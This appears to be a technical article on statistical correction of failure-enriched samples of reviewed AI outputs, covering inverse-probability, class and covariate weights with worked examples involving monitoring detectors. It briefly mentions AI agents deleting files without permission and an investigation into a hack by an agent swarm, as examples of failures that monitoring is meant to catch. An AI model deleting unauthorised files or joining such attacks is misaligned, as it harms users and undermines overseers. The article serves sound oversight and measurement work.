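# Correcting failure-enriched data: selection by label, by features and by classifier flag

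## Failure-enriched data and the weights that correct them

Failure-enriched data are sets of reviewed AI outputs in which failures are much more common than in ordinary use. A failure can be anything a reviewer judges unacceptable, such as an invented citation, instructions for making a weapon, or an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. Developers enrich on purpose because failures are rare and reading is slow, so a set with hundreds of failures is far more useful to them than a set with two. Some people also use the enriched set to estimate how often the model fails, how many failures a detector catches, or how likely a particular output is to be a failure. These estimates are meant to describe the *target distribution*, usually everything the deployed model produces, but figures computed directly from the enriched set describe only that set.

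Survey statisticians dealt with the same problem in the mid-twentieth century. They gave some units a higher chance of selection than others, then weighted each selected unit by one divided by its chance.

### Why reviewers oversample suspected failures

If one output in a thousand fails, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random outputs will find one failure on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that rare but severe failures can matter at deployment scale, and that direct random sampling is a highly inefficient way to estimate their probability.

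Reading transcripts is expensive too. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence.

So developers usually screen outputs with a *detector* first, a classifier that gives each output a suspicion score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack that starts with probes on a model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with human response. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports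 that an earlier OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of records of internal coding agents at work. Cruder signals also help. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and it uses such conversations to anchor its search.

The best-documented case comes from outside AI development. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. Items with higher risk scores from the company's safety models are more likely to enter the daily sample, but the scores are never used as labels. With the same number of labels, this method raised the share of violations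 in the sample 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold in three policy areas, compared with sampling by number of views alone.

### A running example

Suppose a deployed model produces 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are failures. A detector flags 800 of the failures and 9,990 of the sound transcripts. Reviewers read every flagged transcript and an *audit sample*, a random 1% of the unflagged ones.

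| Group | Failures | Sound | Total | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts (target) | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged, all reviewed | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 | 7.4% |
| Unflagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 | 0.02% |
| Audit sample, 1% of unflagged | 2 (expected) | 9,890 | 9,892 | 0.02% |
| Reviewed sample (flagged plus audit) | 802 | 19,880 | 20,682 | 3.9% |

The detector's true *recall*, the share of all failures that it flags, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of sound transcripts that it flags, is 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are failures, is 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%.

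Enrichment has paid off handsomely in one respect. Had the reviewers spent the same effort on 20,682 transcripts drawn at random, they could have expected about 21 failures, and they have 802. But an analyst who treats the reviewed sample as if it were the target gets most of the headline figures wrong:

- The failure rate comes out at 3.9%, about 39 times too high.
- Recall comes out at 800 out of 802, or 99.8%. The detector missed 200 failures, and only about two of them reached a reviewer.
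- The false-positive rate comes out at 9,990 out of 19,880, or 50%, because reviewers read every false alarm and only 1% of the sound transcripts that raised none.
- Precision comes out right, at 7.4%, because reviewers read every flagged transcript.

Recall errs in the flattering direction, and by enough to change a decision about whether a detector is fit for use.

Enrichment also distorts predicted probabilities. The odds of failure are 802 to 19,880, or about 1 to 25, in the reviewed sample, but 1 to 999 in the target. A classifier trained on the sample learns the higher odds, so unless the flag is among its inputs, it will tend to rate ordinary transcripts as far riskier than they are.

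### The weighting identity

The index $i = 1, \dots, N$ runs over the transcripts. The *failure label* $y_i$ is the reviewer's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound output. The *features* $x_i$ are whatever the developer has recorded about the output and can use in analysis, such as its text and topic. The flag $f_i$ is 1 if the detector flagged the output and 0 otherwise. The *selection indicator* $s_i$ is 1 if the output entered the reviewed sample and 0 otherwise. The *selection probability* $p_i$ is the chance, fixed before the draw, that $s_i = 1$. In the example, $p_i = 1$ for a flagged transcript and $p_i = 0.01$ for an unflagged one.

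The analyst wants the total number of failures, $T = \sum_i y_i$, but knows $y_i$ only where $s_i = 1$. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general method for samples with unequal selection probabilities. Divide each observed value by its selection probability and add up:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i\, y_i}{p_i}$$

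In the proof, the labels $y_i$ and the probabilities $p_i$ are fixed, and only $s_i$ is random. Since $s_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, its average over many draws is $p_i$. The average of each term is therefore $p_i y_i / p_i = y_i$, and the average of the sum is $T$. An output with a selection probability of 0.01 would enter the sample about once in a hundred draws, and would count as 100 outputs each time. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls $1/p_i$ the design weight, and points out that when every unit has the same chance of selection, the formula reduces to the ordinary sample average, scaled up to the population.

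The proof does not require the draws to be independent or the detector to be accurate. Horvitz and Thompson already considered how to set selection probabilities from a "supplementary variable", and a detector's score is one such variable. A poor detector widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate. Dobi and colleagues checked this by simulation, degrading the risk score in two stages while holding the labels fixed. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, and the confidence interval grew 27% wider and then 63% wider.

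The proof requires that every $p_i$ be above zero, at least for every failure, and that the analyst know its value. The Pinterest system meets the first requirement by adding a small constant to every item's score, so that even content the safety models rate as harmless has some chance of review.

Dividing $\hat{T}$ by $N$ gives the failure rate. A second version divides by the sum of the weights:

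$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, y_i / p_i}{\sum_i s_i / p_i}$$

The denominator has an average of $N$, so this *ratio form* aims at the same quantity. It is slightly biased in small samples, though the bias fades as the sample grows. In exchange it works when nobody knows $N$, it can never exceed 100%, and a draw that happens to include too many heavily weighted outputs inflates the top and the bottom together. Some quantities leave no choice. Recall is a ratio of two unknown totals, and its weighted estimate is

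$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, f_i\, y_i / p_i}{\sum_i s_i\, y_i / p_i}$$

The same device works for any quantity that is a sum over outputs, including the loss that a learner minimises during training.

Some developers enrich by changing the model that writes the outputs instead of selecting from a pool of existing transcripts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from an amplified version of a model that fails much more often. In one illustrative batch, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures. Each failure is weighted by the probability that the target model would write that output divided by the probability that the amplified model would, and this ratio replaces $1/p_i$ in the same identity. The weighted estimate is right on average if the amplified model can produce every kind of failure the target produces. But a batch of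 practical size can still miss failures that the amplified model rarely writes, and the estimate's variance is large when a few failures carry most of the weight. The paper therefore uses the weighted estimate as a cross-check on another estimate, which extrapolates the logarithm of the failure rate along a straight line.

Weights also don't correct wrong labels, which can greatly distort the measured rate when failures are rare. The running example assumes the reviewers' verdicts are correct. If reviewers instead marked one sound transcript in a thousand as a failure, reviewing the whole target would produce 999 false failures alongside the 1,000 real ones. Dobi and colleagues calculate that, at a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate and 90% recall overstates the rate by about 90%. They monitor both error rates on a subsample drawn with the same known probabilities.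 When false positives become a noticeable part of the measured rate, they correct it with an old formula from medical screening, which subtracts the labeller's false-positive rate from the measured rate and divides the result by the labeller's recall minus its false-positive rate.

### What selection can depend on

In the identity each output has its own $p_i$. It helps to ask what that probability varies with, because the answer determines which shortcuts are available when an analyst has only the labels or only the features to work with. By Bayes' rule, the mix of features and labels in the sample is

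$$P(x, y \mid s=1) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)}{P(s=1)}\, P(x, y)$$

so the whole distortion sits in the factor $P(s=1 \mid x, y)$. There are four possibilities.

| Selection depends on | What stays as in the target | What it may produce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | No shift | A random 1% of all output |
| The label $y$ only | $P(x \mid y)$, what failures and sound outputs look like | Prior shift | Every known failure and 1% of known sound outputs |
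| The features $x$ only | $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of failure given the features | Covariate shift | Extra review of medical conversations |
| Both | Neither, in general | Any mixture of changes | User complaints, which depend on the topic and on whether the answer was bad |

*Prior shift* means the share of failures, $P(y)$, differs between sample and target while $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in both. *Covariate shift* means the mix of features, $P(x)$, differs while $P(y \mid x)$ is the same. The second row of the table holds because, if all failures have an equal chance of selection, the selected ones are a random sample of failures and so have the same mix of features as failures in general. The third row follows from the same argument, applied to outputs that share the same features instead of outputs that share a label.

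You can't tell from the reviewed sample alone which row applies. Selection on features usually changes the share of failures too, since some topics fail more than others, and selection on labels usually changes the mix of topics. A failure share of 3.9% in the sample, when the true share is 0.1%, is consistent with any of the last three rows of the table.

Selection is therefore a mechanism that may cause a shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, list sample selection bias among the causes of shift and say that it is not a shift itself. Many authors do not make this distinction. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, introduce prior shift as the selection of training samples by label and covariate shift as their selection by features, so they identify each shift with one of its causes. Moreno-Torres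 and colleagues collected conflicting definitions of covariate shift. Some hold $P(y \mid x)$ fixed, others mention only a difference between distributions, and one defines the term by a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Their own paper is inconsistent about prior shift, because the formal definition holds $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, which is the standard meaning, but the summary at the end holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed.

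In its wide sense, *sample selection bias* is any distortion that arises because entering the sample depended on something related to the data. Amos Storkey uses a narrower sense in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. There, selection must depend on $y$, usually unintentionally; if it depends only on $x$, the case is simple covariate shift. In one of the chapter's examples, an observer estimates average driving speed by timing cars at a fixed point on a motorway. More fast drivers than slow ones pass the point, so the estimate is too high. When the dependence on the label is deliberate and known, as when a developer discards most of the sound examples, Storkey calls it "imbalanced data".

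Finally, Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the features determine the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior shift for problems in which the label determines the features, as a disease determines its symptoms. By these definitions, a reviewer's verdict on a transcript could never show prior shift, because the verdict follows from the text. The restriction makes sense when the world has changed between datasets, but it is unnecessary when the difference comes from a sampling rule, because a rule that depends only on $y$ leaves $P(x \mid y)$ unchanged whichever way the causation runs.

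## Enrichment by label and class weights

Enrichment is easiest to undo when the chance of selection depends only on the failure label. Medical researchers have long sampled this way. A case-control study might recruit 500 people with a disease and 500 without it, even though the disease is less common in the population. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses such studies as its example of training data whose class proportions don't match the population's.

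In the running example, suppose the developer somehow knows the label of all 1,000,000 transcripts. It keeps all 1,000 failures and a random 1,000 of the 999,000 sound transcripts. The selection probability is 1 for a failure and 1/999 for a sound transcript.

### What the balanced sample gets right

The kept transcripts of each class are a random sample of that class, so $P(x \mid y)$ is the same as in the target. Selection has changed only the prior probabilities of the labels, as Zadrozny (2004) calls them in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*.

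So any figure computed inside a single class needs no correction, and any figure that mixes the two classes does.

| Quantity | Target | Balanced sample (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 99.0% | 89.5% |

Reading every flagged transcript had the opposite effect: precision came out right and recall didn't.

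The two rates that survive are enough to rebuild precision for any failure rate $r$. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, scores them this way:

$$\text{precision at } r = \frac{r \cdot \text{recall}}{r \cdot \text{recall} + (1-r) \cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

With $r = 0.001$ this gives 0.0008 / 0.01079, or 7.4%.

Another response is to stop using measures that change with the class balance. To choose a language model for grading other models' outputs, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of recall and the share of sound outputs left unflagged. That average is 89.5% for the example's detector, in both the sample and the target. It suits their purpose of comparing models by how often each one fails, but it is a poor guide to how much reviewers will have to read. A detector with 99% recall and a 20% false-positive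 rate also scores 89.5%, but its precision in the target is 0.5%. Reviewers would read about 200 transcripts for each failure they found, against 13 or 14 with the original detector.

### Class weights

To make the sample stand in for the target, give each class the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of the class in the target and $Q(y)$ its share in the sample. Failures get 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and sound transcripts get 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. A sound transcript therefore counts 999 times as much as a failure, the same ratio as the inverse-probability weights of 999 and 1. Only the ratio matters in an average or a training loss, and *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives the class weights as $P(y)/Q(y)$ times any positive constant.

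Inverse-probability weights require the analyst to know the sampling rates, and can then be used to estimate the failure rate. For example, 1,000 sound transcripts with a weight of 999 each represent 999,000 transcripts in total. Class weights require the failure rate as an input, so they can't be used to estimate it. Applied to the balanced sample, they return whatever rate the analyst entered, whether 0.1% or 3%.

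Weighted precision on the balanced sample is 800 × 0.002 divided by (800 × 0.002 + 10 × 1.998), which is again 7.4%. But this estimate depends on the roughly ten false alarms in the random draw. Seven would have given a precision of 10.3%, and thirteen would have given 5.8%.

Some developers leave the balanced sample unweighted on purpose, because they care more about missed failures than about false alarms. This is itself a strong weighting, because each false alarm in the sample stands for 999 in the target. Choosing detectors by plain accuracy on the balanced sample therefore treats one missed failure as being as bad as 999 false alarms. That ratio may be about right for weapon instructions but far too high for a clumsy citation. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, use separate factors for the class shares and the seriousness of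 each error. They warn that balancing the classes for its own sake can favour a classifier whose errors do more harm overall.

### Correcting predicted odds

A classifier that learned from the balanced sample gives probabilities that hold for a world in which half of all transcripts fail. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transcript is a failure are the odds before anyone looks at it, $P(1)/P(0)$, times the likelihood ratio $P(x \mid 1)/P(x \mid 0)$. Selection by label changes the first factor and leaves the second alone, so the correction only has to swap one set of starting odds for the other:

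$$\text{odds in target} = \text{odds in sample} \times \frac{P(1)/P(0)}{Q(1)/Q(0)}$$

Here the multiplier is 1/999. A predicted probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Counting gives the same result. Among ten sampled transcripts with a score of 0.9, nine are failures and one is sound. Each failure represents one transcript and the sound one represents 999, so the group represents 1,008 transcripts, nine of them failures.

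| Predicted on the balanced sample | Probability in deployment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 90.9% |

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the result for two classes. Saerens and colleagues give it for any number of classes, multiplying the predicted probability of each class by $P(y)/Q(y)$ and then dividing by the sum so that the results add to one. The correction does not change the order of the transcripts, so a developer who only wants the 500 most suspicious ones can skip it.

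Elkan stresses that the theorem is about true probabilities, regardless of how a classifier estimates them. Estimation error matters a great deal when failures are rare, because everything between "probably fine" and "almost certainly a failure" falls between scores of 0.99 and 0.9999, and 2,000 examples give very little information about that range. If the classifier's top group holds 100 failures and one sound transcript, the corrected probability of failure for the group is 9.1%. It would be 4.8% with two sound transcripts and 100% with none.

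Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, measured how closely real classifiers follow the formula by training pairs of models that differed only in their class weights. In theory, a weight of $w$ on the rare class multiplies the odds by $w$, and dividing by $w$ afterwards restores them. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, departed from this. On a bank's product data, with weights from 78 to over 8 million, 16.6% of the weighted model's predictions were stored as exactly 1.0, and no correction of the odds can change a 1.0. Fitting an increasing curve from scores to observed frequencies on separate labelled data brought a ranking score that had fallen from 0.808 to 0.117 back up to 0.784. A small neural network trained on the same rows followed the formula much more closely, so the error depends on the learner as well as the weight.

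Balancing can also reduce accuracy in a way that no correction can undo. *TWGuard* (2026) trained one version of a safety classifier for Taiwanese users on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe examples and another on balanced data. The version trained on the natural share had higher precision, fewer false positives and slightly lower recall, which a shift in the odds would explain. But it also had higher precision at most levels of recall, and moving the balanced version's threshold could not have closed that gap.

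### Testing the premises

All of this holds if the developer knew the labels before sampling, knows the true failure rate, and kept examples at random within each class.

Selection by label assumes that labels exist before selection, which is nearly always false for a whole deployment. Someone has to read a transcript to label it, unless a program can supply the label, as when a test suite records whether an agent's code ran. In practice, selection by label mostly means thinning data that has already been reviewed. For example, a team with 20,000 labeled transcripts might discard most of those labeled sound to make a training set. Class weights then correct only for the thinning. If a detector's flags determined which transcripts reviewers read, the weights leave that distortion in place.

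An error in the failure rate changes the corrected odds by nearly the same factor. If the true rate were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the 0.9% in the example would be 1.8%.

The older of the two methods in Saerens and colleagues can estimate the rate without new labels. It corrects the share of the target that the detector flags, using the recall and false-positive rate from the sample. Pinterest uses the same method to correct for its labeller's errors. With exact inputs, the method gives the correct rate. The detector flags 1.079% of the target, and (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) is 0.1%. But the 1% false-positive rate comes from ten false alarms among 1,000 sound transcripts. Eleven would make the estimate negative, and seven would make it 0.48%, nearly five times too high.

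Saerens and colleagues propose an iterative method instead. It starts with the sample's failure share as an estimate, uses that to correct the classifier's prediction for every unlabelled target output, averages the corrected predictions to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In a test on artificial data with a true share of 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, against 18.1% for the older method. Lemberger and Panico report estimates from 18.0% to 24.8% on three medical datasets with a true share of 20%. These are decent results for common classes, but none of the tests involved a share close to one in a thousand. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still assumes that $P(x \mid y)$ is unchanged, and notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before their probabilities can be used as inputs. For rare failures, reviewing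 a random sample is a much safer way to learn the rate.

A developer can easily break the assumption of random choice within each class without noticing, for example by dropping very long transcripts or by keeping the sound transcripts that look most like failures because they are more instructive. If the detector flags 30% of those near misses, the sample will show a false-positive rate of 30% instead of 1%. No class weight can correct this, because the weight multiplies the false alarms and the other sound transcripts equally. Elkan warns that changing the number of examples in a class must not change the distribution within it, and that choosing them by a fixed rule risks bias if the rule is correlated with some property of the examples.

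Adding invented examples can also break the premise. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the odds correction after SMOTE, a technique that creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. The correction did not reduce the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a curve on held-out data reduced it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the correction failed because interpolation changes what the rare class looks like. That is plausible, but the same type of model had an error of 0.082 without resampling, and a correction for class shares would not remove that error. Still, a developer who adds model-written variants to a failure set risks the same kind of change.

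### Failures of different kinds

Failures are usually of several different kinds, and developers have good reasons to keep some kinds at higher rates than others. Suppose, for this case only, that the 1,000 failures consist of 900 invented citations, of which the detector flags 765, and 100 unauthorised deletions, of which it flags 35. Overall recall is still 80%. The developer has plenty of invented citations, so it keeps a random 100 of them along with all 100 deletions. The sample should contain 85 flagged citations and 35 flagged deletions, so recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

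So even recall, which selection by label should not change, is now wrong. A single weight for all failures can't correct it, because it multiplies the caught and the missed equally. Treating each kind of failure as a separate class does correct it. Each citation gets a weight of 9 and each deletion a weight of 1, and recall is (85 × 9 + 35) / (100 × 9 + 100), which is 80% again. The odds correction for several classes works the same way, with the probabilities of the different kinds of failure added at the end.

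This requires a record of each failure's kind and of how many of each kind there were before thinning. A transcript with both an invented citation and a deletion has a weight of 1, not 9, because every transcript with a deletion was kept. If the developer dropped a kind altogether, weighting cannot recover it.

Uneven class sizes also cause trouble in training, as Keeman and Keeman (2026) found in *aipsy-judge*. They fine-tuned an open model to grade the psychological safety of chatbot replies on six scales, such as empathy, the safety of advice, and boundaries (whether the chatbot resists encouraging dependence). The training scores came from three commercial models, blended according to how well each agreed with a psychologist. Only about 17% of the replies were failures, so Keeman and Keeman included each one three times in the training data.

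Fine-tuning slightly lowered the model's agreement with the training scores, from 0.64 to 0.63 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Keeman and Keeman attributed this to the mix of failures. About 92% of them involved advice or boundaries, so tripling every failure mostly added more of those two kinds. In the training data, 36% of replies failed on boundaries and 13% on advice, against true shares of 17% and 6%, and the model learned to fail replies on those scales indiscriminately. When they repeated only the rarer kinds of failure and left advice and boundary failures at their natural number, agreement rose to 0.75 and the share of failures the model caught rose from 37% to 49%.

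| Agreement with the training scores | Before fine-tuning | All failures tripled | Only rare kinds repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Tripling every failure left the proportions among the failures unchanged, but it was not selection by label for any one scale, because the six scales share one training set. A reply that fails only on boundaries is a sound example for advice, so tripling it changes the mix of sound examples for advice. This is a likely reason why recalibration recovered only about 16% of the overall shortfall. Pure selection by label would have shifted the scores without changing their order, and recalibration would have fixed them.

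The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from one project, whose reference scores rely on a single psychologist. Keeman and Keeman also measured agreement on the same pool of 3,000 replies that supplied the training examples. Even the best version was slightly worse than the original model on advice and boundaries. Its training set no longer had the natural mix of failures, so anyone estimating recall from that set would need a separate weight for each kind of failure.

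## Enrichment by features and covariate weights

Reviewers rarely know whether a transcript is a failure before they read it, but they often know its length, its topic, or which tools the model could use. A developer who suspects that some of these go with failure can review more of the transcripts that have them. Selection then depends on the recorded features alone:

$$P(s=1 \mid x, y) = P(s=1 \mid x)$$

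So two transcripts with the same features have the same chance of review, even if one is a failure and the other is sound. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x, s=1) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}\, P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$$

and the sample gives the right chance of failure for any given set of features. It gives the wrong picture of what failures look like, $P(x \mid y)$, because failures from the heavily reviewed parts of the traffic crowd out the rest.

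### The shell-access example

Suppose the model had shell access, meaning it could run commands on a computer, in 50,000 of the million transcripts. These transcripts contain 600 of the 1,000 failures. The developer reviews a random 10% of the transcripts with shell access and a random 1% of the rest.

| Group | Transcripts | Failures | Reviewed | Failures found (expected) | Weight | Weighted failures |
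|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell access | 50,000 | 600 | 5,000 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| No shell access | 950,000 | 400 | 9,500 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 14,500 | 64 | | 1,000 |

The raw failure rate in the sample is 0.44%, while the true rate is 0.1%. The rates within each group are correct, at 1.2% with shell access and 0.042% without. Weighting each case by one divided by its group's review rate, which is 10 with shell access and 100 without, recovers the 1,000 failures.

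An analyst who knows only the mix of features can get equivalent weights by comparing the target with the sample. If $Q(x)$ is the share of the sample with features $x$, Bayes' rule gives $Q(x) = P(s=1 \mid x)\,P(x)/P(s=1)$, so

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}$$

Transcripts with shell access make up 5% of the target and 34.5% of the sample, so their weight is 0.145. Those without it make up 95% of the target and 65.5% of the sample, so their weight is 1.45. The two weights differ by the same ten-to-one ratio as before.

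The 64 failures in the enriched sample improve the estimate of the overall rate less than their number suggests. A random sample of 14,500 transcripts would contain about 15 failures and give a standard error of about 260. The enriched sample reduces that only to about 210, because most of the uncertainty comes from the four failures that have a weight of 100 each.

Class weights give the wrong mix of failures here. If the analyst already knows that the total is 1,000, counting each of the 64 failures as 15.6 restores it. But 60 of the 64 had shell access, so 94% of the weighted failures do too, when the true share is 60%. A team that used these figures to divide its safety work would plan for about 62 failures without shell access, when there are 400.

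The odds correction for label selection is also harmful. A classifier that has shell access among its inputs learns the right failure rates, 1.2% and 0.042%, without correction. The correction multiplies its odds by the ratio of the target's starting odds to the sample's, about 0.23, which turns 1.2% into 0.27%. The corrected predictions sum to 227 failures over the million transcripts.

### Zadrozny's theorem

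Zadrozny set out the four cases of selection shown in the table in the first section and argued that selection on features matters most in practice. In the terms statisticians use for missing data, selection on neither features nor label is "missing completely at random", selection on features is "missing at random", and selection on both features and label is "not missing at random".

For selection on features, the paper proves a bias correction theorem. Let $h$ be any classifier and $\ell$ any loss, such as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If every $x$ has some chance of selection, then

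$$E[\ell(h(x), y)] = E\left[\frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}\,\ell(h(x), y) \;\middle|\; s=1\right]$$

The left side is the average loss over the target, and the right side is a weighted average over the selected sample. To prove it, note that a pair $(x, y)$ turns up in the sample with probability $P(s=1 \mid x, y)\,P(x, y)/P(s=1)$. Multiplying by the weight cancels $P(s=1)$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}\,P(x, y)$$

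The fraction equals 1 because selection does not depend on the label once $x$ is known, which leaves the target distribution. No other step of the proof depends on how selection worked, so if selection did depend on the label, the fraction is exactly the remaining error.

Zadrozny recommends rejection sampling for training instead of multiplying losses by weights. Each example is kept with a probability proportional to its weight. In the shell-access example, this would keep every transcript without shell access and one in ten of those with it. The result is an ordinary 1% sample of the traffic, with about ten failures. It is unbiased, but a single draw discards about 54 of the 64 failures that the developer had collected.

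### When a learner can do without weights

Selection on features does not change $P(y \mid x)$, so a learner that models only $P(y \mid x)$ might not need weights. Zadrozny calls such learners "local", and calls a learner "global" if its output also depends on $P(x)$, even with unlimited data.

Logistic regression, which fits $P(y \mid x)$ directly, was classified as local. Naive Bayes and decision trees were classified as global. Naive Bayes multiplies together a separate probability for each feature, and selection distorts those probabilities in ways that don't cancel. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and the failure rate given one feature depends on the mix of all the others, which selection has changed. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes, are local when a clean boundary exists. The usual "soft-margin" version is global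 because it tolerates some errors and adds them up, so a crowded region of the sample has more influence on the boundary.

Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. The experiment used 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples at each training-set size and measured every classifier's error on the full, unbiased test set. For logistic regression, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank as the samples grew. Adding biased examples increased the error of naive Bayes. The soft-margin support vector machine improved with more data, but the gap did not close. Decision trees performed very well under selection, which did not fit the theory. Zadrozny suggested that biased splits may do little harm when the class estimates at the ends of the branches are still right.

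About a year later, Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, revised this classification in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argue that a learner can be local on one dataset and global on another, depending on whether it can represent the true relationship in the data. When they built artificial data that suited naive Bayes and decision trees, selection harmed neither.

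They also trained classifiers to tell which of two online discussion groups a post came from, using earlier posts for training and later ones for testing. In one pair of groups, a decision tree's error was 20.3%, compared with 10.5% when they shuffled the posts first. They conclude that logistic regression can also do worse, but their table gives little support for this. Logistic regression's error rose in only two of the six pairs, by at most 0.3 percentage points, and fell in the other four.

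Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had already proved the general result for models with a fixed set of parameters. If the model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters gives the true $P(y \mid x)$, the best weight with enough data is $P(x)/Q(x)$. If the model is well specified, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two.

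The shell-access example shows why. A model that predicts one failure rate for every transcript can't be right for both groups, and the weights determine how much each group's errors count in choosing that rate. The model predicts 0.44% without weights and 0.1% with them. A model with a separate rate for each group can fit both, so weights would only add noise.

Shimodaira had compared unweighted fitting only with other ways of weighting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, for a well-specified model and enough data, no method beats unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. They also proved that in some misspecified cases unweighted fitting converges to the wrong answer however much data it gets, while weighted fitting converges to the right one.

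They suggest that modern large models are flexible enough to count as roughly well specified. That may be true, but the theorem also needs a lot of data. In their logistic regression example, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, though they say this threshold may be higher than necessary. A network with more parameters than examples has far fewer examples than this threshold. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that most of the later results in favour of skipping weights also assume a well-specified model.

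Some experimental evidence supports Shimodaira's distinction. Lemberger and Panico describe a test on 699 tumour records in which the experimenters biased the training set by features, then estimated weights to undo the bias. The weights helped most when the experimenters forced the classifier to be simple. They helped moderately when it was very flexible, and made results slightly worse when its flexibility was intermediate.

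### Why evaluation still needs weights

A developer with a flexible classifier and good features can reasonably train without weights, but testing still needs them. Recall, precision and the failure rate are averages over the target distribution, so they depend on $P(x)$ however good the classifier is. Zadrozny concludes that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training.

Suppose that the running example's detector flags 540 of the 600 failures with shell access (90%) and 260 of the 400 without (65%), so its overall recall is still 80%. In the reviewed sample it should flag, on average, 54 of the 60 failures with shell access and 2.6 of the 4 without, for an unweighted recall of 88%. Recall within each group is right, but the sample overrepresents failures with shell access, which the detector catches more often. Weighting the two groups by 10 and 100 respectively brings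 overall recall back to 80%. The same error affects ordinary cross-validation and can lead a developer to choose the worse of two detectors.

Zadrozny took real records of donors to a charity, whose average gift was 15.62, and selected richer donors with probability 0.9 and poorer ones with probability 0.3. Over 1,000 repeated draws, the unweighted average was consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on 15.62, with slightly more spread than the unweighted ones.

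*What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) uses a long-running American household survey that deliberately included extra low-income families. The survey's unweighted poverty rate for 1967 is 26%, while the weighted rate is 12%, close to the official 13%.

### The premise: every variable that drove the selection

All of this depends on $x$ containing every variable that influenced who got reviewed. In one of Zadrozny's examples, doctors decide which patients get a treatment, and a model trained on the treated patients predicts side effects. The model's inputs have to include whatever the doctors looked at, even if it doesn't directly affect the side effects.

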